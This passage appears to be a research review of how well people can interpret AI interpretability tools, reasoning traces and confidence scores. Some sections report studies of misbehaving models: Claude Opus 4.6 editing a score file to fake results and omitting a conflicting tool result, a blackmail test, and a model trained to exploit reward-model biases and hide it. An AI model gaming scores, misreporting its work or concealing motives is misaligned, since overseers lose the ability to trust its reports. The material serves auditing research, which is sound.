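A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of activations for each token, usually several thousand numbers long. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite such a list, h, as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern on the current token. Training rewards the autoencoder for matching h closely while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.

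A person or another language model has to propose a label for each of the autoencoder's features, based on the passages where that feature is most active. These labels can be wrong in the same ways that "cats and cars" may have been for the image unit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may also lack a feature for something the model represents. A reader therefore can't conclude that a concept is absent just because no feature for it was active.

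An attribution graph shows how features affected the output on one prompt. Software estimates how much a small change in each feature would change the output, then multiplies that by the feature's strength. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and each extra unit would raise an answer's score by 0.3, its estimated contribution is 0.6. The result is a diagram with features as boxes and contributions as arrows. The reader has to find the path that matters. The label on each box is somebody's guess, and one wrong label can lead to a wrong conclusion even if all the arrows are right.

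### A ranked list of words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the software calculates how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would change the activations at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. It averages these rates of change over 1,000 prompts:

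J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read a particular list of activations, the software multiplies it by this average and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token:

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into scores, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Because of the averaging, the top words are ones that these activations would make the model more likely to say in many contexts, not only this one.

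*J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears in the lens's list of words at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The article warns that such a list looks convincing because we already know the intended answer.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar question about the number of legs and replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern. The answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern. In a larger set of concept swaps, such as France for China, the answer fitted the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled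 the strength of the swap.

The lens produces lists of words, and the reader has to do much of the interpretation. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just show the model's prediction of the next word. In the layers between, the reader has to recognize which words belong together, such as "prompt" and "injection", the name of an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The reader also has to work out how words are related, because a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show the connection. Some lists make no sense even to the researchers who built the lens, and they don't know whether these are noise or something they fail to recognize.

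Even a clear word in the readout can have several explanations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it decided to do this, the word "realistic" appeared in the readout. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects an intention to make the false numbers look plausible. That fits what the model did next, but the same word could appear if the model were only working out what scores such a system normally gets.

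### Putting questions to a second model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Software inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt, and the user types a question such as "What is the secret word?" Anthropic reported that oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tests, which used models that researchers had trained to have secrets or flaws. It said that using an oracle is almost as simple as talking to a chatbot, except that the user also has to choose which activations to give it.

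Other researchers found the answers hard to use. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes work done under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan with oracles for the open model Qwen 3. The researchers asked the oracle what Qwen 3 was uncertain about, or whether it lacked information, as it worked through problems in subjects such as geometry and physics. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic. The oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most math problems. Other answers were specific but wrong. On a problem about arranging plates around a table, the oracle said the model was considering the letters in "BANANA".

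Even a right answer may not come from the activations. More than half of the oracle's training examples required it to produce words near a given token, so it may simply recover the nearby text. It may also answer from facts it learned in training. The researchers asked an oracle whether Qwen was concealing information about three topics that are politically sensitive in China. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with Qwen's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. It was a retrained copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts. Anyone who uses an oracle should therefore also ask the question without the activations, which a newcomer might not think to do.

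Another of their tests kept the oracle from using clues in nearby text. The model received either a complete problem or one that lacked a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers then gave the oracle the activations from neutral phrases that were identical in both versions, such as "That means we only need to". Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. It also reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems. The activations on those phrases may not have encoded whether a fact was missing, in which case no tool could have detected it, but the false alarms are a problem either way.

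The oracles did detect some things that the text didn't show. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" pattern to the model's activations, its text hardly changed, but the oracle mentioned the sea and an eagerness to explore. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why the model had changed course, the oracle scored 66%, compared with 47% for a language model that was given only the text. That is a difference of only about three answers.

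Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also found that a list of options helps. Oracles give no measure of confidence with their answers, so they compared five ways of estimating it, using models that had learned a secret word. Having the oracle score every candidate word gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. But this only works if the user can list the possible answers in advance, and an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model often can't.

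A concept also isn't necessarily absent just because an oracle doesn't mention it. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle can fail to mention a concept even when a simple classifier can detect it in the activations.

### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Anthropic presented in May 2026, needs no question. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer, V, turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the average error:

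error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Before this training starts, both copies learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which the researchers asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The descriptions therefore sound like plausible thoughts from the start, whether or not they are accurate. The reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

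The error formula doesn't compare the description with the text or with what the model is doing, so a false detail can earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor. The invented king in a description of a text about a historical dynasty may be an example, since a wrong name can still point the reconstructor toward the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most on average, but deleting false claims related to the subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

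True information can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, illustrate this with activations that point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and left and right average out to zero. When all activations have length 1, the lowest average error it can achieve is

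2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

Lek and colleagues also had a language model check descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or didn't support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a description of it gave three other names. Yet the descriptions contained a lot of useful information. A language model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

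The high rate of unsupported claims may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because some of those claims may be true. For example, a description may correctly say that a model plans to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit" before the word appears in the text. Invented names are harder to explain this way. More training did not make the descriptions more truthful in either of two studies. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in the three models they trained autoencoders for, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant with Claude.

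How far a reader can trust a description of a model's activations depends on what the reader wants from it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one autoencoder's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor converted competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activations were closest to the real ones won. The autoencoder's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a fluent version of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference could be due to chance.

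Denamganaï argues that people would do no better, since they can't compare a description with the activations. But the test counts the autoencoder's original description as true. If a claim in it was also invented, replacing that claim with another invented one might make little difference to the reconstruction. The result still gives good reason to trust a description's general subject more than its details.

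Paraphrasing the autoencoder's descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so they don't seem to rely on a private code that would make them useless to people.

### One sum, read with two tools

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, despite instructions to report results accurately.

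Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first read the autoencoder's descriptions. These suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool ran and had gone back to that number when it answered. They also mentioned deception, and someone new to the tool might have concluded that Claude had planned to lie. The researchers noticed that these mentions appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, not before it, and concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

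The researchers then made an attribution graph. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while Claude read the problem, before it used the tool. Another feature, for "ends in 92", was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, the first more strongly. This supports the conclusion that Claude had calculated the answer in advance, but it doesn't settle whether Claude meant to deceive. That judgment depends on how the researchers interpreted the position of a few words.

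Researchers also checked the descriptions against training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. One question mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are strong support for the descriptions because they existed independently of them.

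The researchers can also edit a description. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own. Claude's line now usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the procedure succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

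Reading these descriptions takes no special vocabulary, but checking them and deciding where to look require expertise. Describing every token in a long transcript takes too much computation, so researchers have to choose which tokens to describe. In the blackmail test, they sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the descriptions contained fewer signs that Claude suspected a test than Claude's own text did. The choice of layer also matters. In a model with a planted motive, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned the motive, while autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not.

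### Where people practice

Much of the practice available to newcomers is informal. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals, has interactive demonstrations of the Jacobian lens and of natural language autoencoders on open models. The lens's developers encourage readers to build intuition by exploring its readouts. Visitors can catch an invented name by comparing an autoencoder's description with the text, but they get no feedback on claims about what the model was planning or suspecting. Some newcomers learn by doing supervised research. The tests of oracles on Qwen were done through MATS, a mentored research program, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the first version of the natural language autoencoder while in Anthropic's fellowship program.

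Models with a planted property can provide the missing feedback, as planted triggers can for image networks. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025 from Claude Haiku 3.5. It had a hidden motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators have to find the motive that connects these habits.

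Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to AI agents instead of people. Without access to the training data, agents that could use a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Successful agents typically got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found a description of that habit as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits but not the idea that linked them. The natural language autoencoder helped the agents connect the habits but didn't help them discover significantly more.

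The agents' assumptions also mattered. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the fault to be. A person with the same expectation could make the same mistake, even with readable output.

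People who practice on models with planted properties may also find real models harder to read. Researchers who tested oracles on Qwen suspect that training a secret into a model leaves an unusually strong trace in its activations, which would explain why oracles did well in the original tests and poorly on more ordinary tasks. The same could happen to a person who learned from such models.

Little of this evidence involves human readers. Lek and colleagues used language models as judges, Denamganaï used a reconstructor, and the auditors were AI agents. Two of the researchers behind the natural language autoencoder did grade 186 descriptions by hand, and they agreed with an automatic grader 97% of the time, but they were judging whether a description indicated that Claude suspected a test, not whether Claude actually did. These studies can't show how much training people need to read the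 output of such tools well, or whether non-experts would notice the invented details.

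## Can people learn to follow a model's written reasoning?

Anyone who knows the language can read a model's written reasoning, without first choosing which layers or tokens to examine. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out many steps before they answer, now produce a lot of it. The text is better evidence of which earlier sentences led the model to write a later one than of what the model computed, which may include things it never wrote down. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text helps produce the answer but does not faithfully explain the computation, so it can omit things that influenced the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that activations contain more information than the text about which steps matter, so even a perfect reader of the text would miss some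 of it.

### Which sentence led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They used reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 grade-school math problems. To check whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted it, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. Sentence c influenced sentence t if

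M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the math problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two results were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants saw the reasoning up to that sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick which of the four, if deleted, would change the 60-meter sentence. A hint showed how the changed sentence would begin. One option restated the length of the sprints, but the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

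Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions each. On average, they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%, which guessing would produce less than once in a thousand attempts, so a few people may have had some skill. Accuracy was unrelated to a science background, frequent use of AI or time spent on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

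Participants do not seem to have learned much during the test. Their accuracy showed no reliable trend, although their time per question fell from about 81 seconds to 43 as they got used to the task. However, Levy and colleagues do not describe giving any feedback, so their participants may have been in the same position as the Czech readers who were never told which passages were human. Feedback would be easy to provide, because the deletion method gives a right answer for every question. Learners might still have to practice on each model separately, since participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9%, worse than guessing, on Qwen-3's.

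The test also uses an unusual standard for dependence. In another problem, Carla has to restart a download from the beginning, and the model writes a question about whether she loses her progress. Most people thought this question depended on the sentence that mentioned the restart, but the right answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." With that sentence deleted, the model wrote a similar one in place of the question. It might have written the question a sentence or two later, but the method compares only one sentence. Deleting a sentence that repeats a fact may also change nothing, because the fact is still in the problem. The low scores therefore show that people can't predict what a deletion does to the next sentence, but they are weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

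### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

People do better when they read the reasoning as an argument and look for the faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants found the exact step with the error 66.1% of the time when they read ordinary step-by-step text, and 85.2% of the time when they saw the same kind of reasoning as an interactive graph. Finding the faulty step is useful for checking an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on that step.

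Long reasoning is harder to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) called it repetitive and poorly structured, and they lost track when the model corrected itself or changed direction. To find errors, some examined the initial plan, others examined the main assumptions and results, and one looked where the model kept repeating itself. Several resorted to a web search or their own knowledge.

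### Predicting the answer to a related question

An explanation that truly describes how a model decides should help people predict its other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't, so its explanation was sensible but misled the reader about how it would answer.

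The annotators first passed an exam on the task. They then judged whether each explanation implied an answer to a related yes/no question, and set aside the roughly 40% of questions where it didn't. On the rest, their predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's between 81% and 84% of the time. The results were similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering.

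These scores have no baseline, because nobody predicted the answers without an explanation. One check still shows that the explanations guided people's predictions. When the researchers made the models defend an answer they had not chosen, the share of predictions that matched the models' answers fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (a correlation of about 0.02), so readers can't identify reliable explanations by whether they make sense.

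*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) added the missing baseline by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to related questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, which may well be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' comments suggest when an explanation helps. Some predicted GPT-4's answer correctly when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned a program that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. On questions that reversed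 an assumption in the original, people scored only 36% without explanations and 40% with them. A persuasive detail in an explanation could also distract people. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Most later research uses language models as the readers, which is cheaper but may exaggerate the benefit. In the same 2026 experiment, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The models could apparently give no answer instead of guessing, which would explain part of the gap. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

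Even with models as readers, the results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that models' explanations of themselves help, based mainly on decisions about tables of data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and odd behavior on open-ended prompts, and found no benefit from two Qwen models' explanations. After the researchers trained those models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that showing readers the sentence that had most influenced the answer helped more than rewriting this evidence as fluent prose.

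### Contradictions and sources

People who use a chatbot mostly want to know whether to believe the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared them with existing chatbots, so that they could add or remove an explanation and links to sources. The share of people who agreed with Theta depended on what they saw:

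| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Wrong answers look more convincing than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that much of the extra reliance that written explanations produced was on wrong predictions.

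A contradiction in an explanation can make readers doubt a wrong answer. In one explanation, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions may not account for all of this difference. They arose by accident, in the explanations for three of the 12 wrong answers, and those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

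In this set, every answer whose explanation contradicted itself was wrong. But a reader who rejected only those answers would still have accepted the other nine wrong ones. About 70% of people accepted the wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues did not teach anyone to look for contradictions. A short lesson might help, since noticing the one about Brazil takes only rough division. In longer or more technical text, readers may need to know the subject to see that two statements conflict.

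### Full reasoning, summaries and arguments on both sides

Developers often show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, and people prefer the summary. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had separate groups of 25 people rate different versions of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a five-point scale. People rated their understanding of the full text at 3.46 and of the summaries at 4.55. They also rated the full text as much more mentally demanding (4.65, compared with 2.87).

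These ratings don't show that people judge answers better after reading a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested that with high school graduates and problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each group. The shares of wrong answers accepted follow from the other figures that the researchers published:

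| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against an answer improve their judgment. Their figures give limited support to this. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and hardly any more wrong ones. Overall, they judged as well as people who read both sides. Those who read both sides had the lowest rate of accepting wrong answers, six percentage points below the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged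 only about 100 wrong answers, so that difference could easily be chance.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran a much larger experiment on the length of reasoning, in which 752 people predicted hiring decisions from candidates' ratings with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, participants also saw a personality rating, which they knew the AI didn't have. This rating counted for more than education or experience, so people now had good reason to overrule the AI. Those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw one line of reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw three, so whether people saw any reasoning mattered more than how long it was.

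The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one. Part of this gap arose because reasoning had slightly improved people's decisions in the first half, when the AI had all the information they had. In the second half, they would have had to learn to give the same kind of reasoning less weight. The researchers deliberately gave no feedback between rounds, so participants couldn't find out how often their own first decision had been better than the AI's advice.

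## How do people learn what a model's stated confidence is worth?

A confidence score is quicker to read than written reasoning, but people need to see many outcomes to learn how far to believe it. In the most direct experiment, most people learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 cases. But the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and people saw the outcome every time. Real scores separate them less clearly, and in ordinary use people often never find out whether an answer was right.

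### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a model falls short of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

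Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the group's average stated confidence, and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. For example, an invented model might give these 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
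| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |

The ECE is 14 points, usually written as 0.14. The model is slightly underconfident at 60% and overconfident at the other two levels. The formula counts both kinds of error the same way.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. If this model marked every answer 69%, its ECE would be zero, since 69 of the 100 answers are right, but nobody could tell from the scores which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 on average if the scores are random, and 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

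### What the reader has to learn

A reader has to learn how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence, and when their own judgment is better than the model's. Suppose a person gets 70% of a certain kind of two-answer question right, and the model states 90% confidence in its answers to those questions. When the two disagree, one of them must be right. If the model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, it will be right in 79% of the disagreements (0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7)). If it is right only 70% of the time, the person and the model are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

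People have some sense of when they are likely to be right. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals. But this sense can fail without feedback. Milička and colleagues found that only the Czech readers who got feedback did better than chance at the highest level of certainty.

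People also use their own confidence to decide whether to follow an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, drawn from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest.

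Asking people whether they trust a system the right amount doesn't show whether they do. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) asked 342 AI users such questions but did not measure how well the systems they used performed.

### Why outcomes teach slowly

Out of 20 cases marked 90%, a calibrated model gets 18 right on average, while an overconfident model that is right only 70% of the time averages 14. Both counts vary by chance, so 20 cases may not be enough to tell the models apart. The overconfident model will get 17 or more right about 11% of the time, and the calibrated one will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

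Imagine an ideal reader who knows that the model is one of these two, considers them equally likely and counts every outcome. This reader makes the fewest mistakes by calling the model calibrated if it gets at least 17 of 20 right, and will still be wrong 12% of the time. With fewer outcomes, the reader does much worse:

| Outcomes seen | Calls the model calibrated if it gets | Wrong about a calibrated model | Wrong about an overconfident model | Wrong on average |
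|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | at least 33 right | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | at least 17 right | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | all 5 right | 41% | 17% | 29% |
| 2 | both right | 19% | 49% | 34% |

Someone who learns the outcome of one case in four will see only five outcomes from 20 cases marked 90%. Someone who learns one in ten will see two, and would need 400 such cases to see 40 outcomes. Smaller errors are also harder to notice. If the overconfident model were right 80% of the time instead of 70%, the ideal reader would confuse it with the calibrated model 26% of the time after 20 outcomes.

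Real readers have a harder task than this. They don't know in advance how accurate the model might be, few of them keep a tally, and most models give many different scores. The outcomes they see may also be unrepresentative. Someone who checks only the answers that look suspicious will find a higher error rate than the model has overall.

### Fifty cases with feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants each judge an AI's answers over 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched colored dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which color had more dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. There were equal numbers of dots of each color, so participants couldn't work out the answer themselves and had to rely on the AI's stated confidence.

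The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the meaning of its scores differed between four groups. For the standard group, scores above 50% usually meant that the AI was right. For the group with an overconfident AI, the best cut-off was 75%, and for the group with an underconfident AI, it was 25%. The fourth group had an AI with reversed confidence, which was usually right when its score was low. These are the shares of correct judgments:

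| The AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers assumed that each person converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into a belief about how likely it is to be right, v:

log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its score. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's surprise:

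new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log-odds(c)

Here g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α and β are the person's learning rates. If someone gave the AI a 90% chance of being right and it was wrong, the surprise is −0.9, so their trust falls sharply. If it was right, the surprise is only 0.1. The full model has separate learning rates for the AI's right and wrong answers, and it matched 75% of people's judgments.

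In the group with an overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from around 0.5 to almost 3. Together, these averages mean that people at first expected the AI to be right whenever its score was above roughly 25%. By the end, they expected this only above about 66%, much closer to the best cut-off of 75%.

Learning only b and w means people don't have to learn the AI's accuracy separately at every score, but they may struggle when a score means the opposite of what they expect. When confidence was reversed, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The slow learners in the reversed group ended with w near zero, so they had mostly stopped using the score but hadn't learned to reverse it.

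These scores were unusually easy to learn from. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and Li and Steyvers's settings imply that right answers scored higher than wrong ones in more than 99% of pairs (or lower, when confidence was reversed). Each outcome therefore gave a clear hint about where the cut-off was. With a real model, some answers marked 90% are wrong even if the score is accurate, so one mistake doesn't show that the reader's cut-off is too low.

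The session also lasted only about nine minutes, so it can't show whether the learning would persist or carry over to another AI. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they didn't test this. Their participants couldn't learn when to prefer their own judgment, because they had no information of their own.

### When the score is right but decisions don't improve

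People can use an accurate confidence score sensibly and still make no better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They completed 20 practice cases and 40 test cases, with feedback after each. In the test, they first made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, in words such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these scores were accurate.

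People who saw the score relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the score made little difference. Even people who had to decide whether to hand a case over before seeing the AI's prediction relied on it more when its confidence was high. People who saw no score relied on the AI about equally at all levels of confidence, so 60 cases with feedback did not teach them to recognize which cases it was likely to get wrong. (Other researchers have tried to teach this directly, by describing the kinds of input on which a model fails.)

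Seeing the score did not make people's final decisions more accurate. On their own, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Cases where the AI's confidence was low were usually hard for people too, so rejecting its prediction rarely helped. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them the marital status of the person in each case, which their version of the AI didn't use. This made no significant difference, perhaps because that version was almost as accurate as the full one. A score might be more useful to experts who have information the AI lacks.

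In a second experiment, nine people saw how much each attribute had contributed to the AI's prediction instead of a confidence score. The researchers had hoped people would doubt predictions that lacked strong reasons, but people relied on the AI about equally whether its hidden confidence was high or low. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations did not affect people's confidence in their decisions, though high certainty from the AI raised it slightly, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

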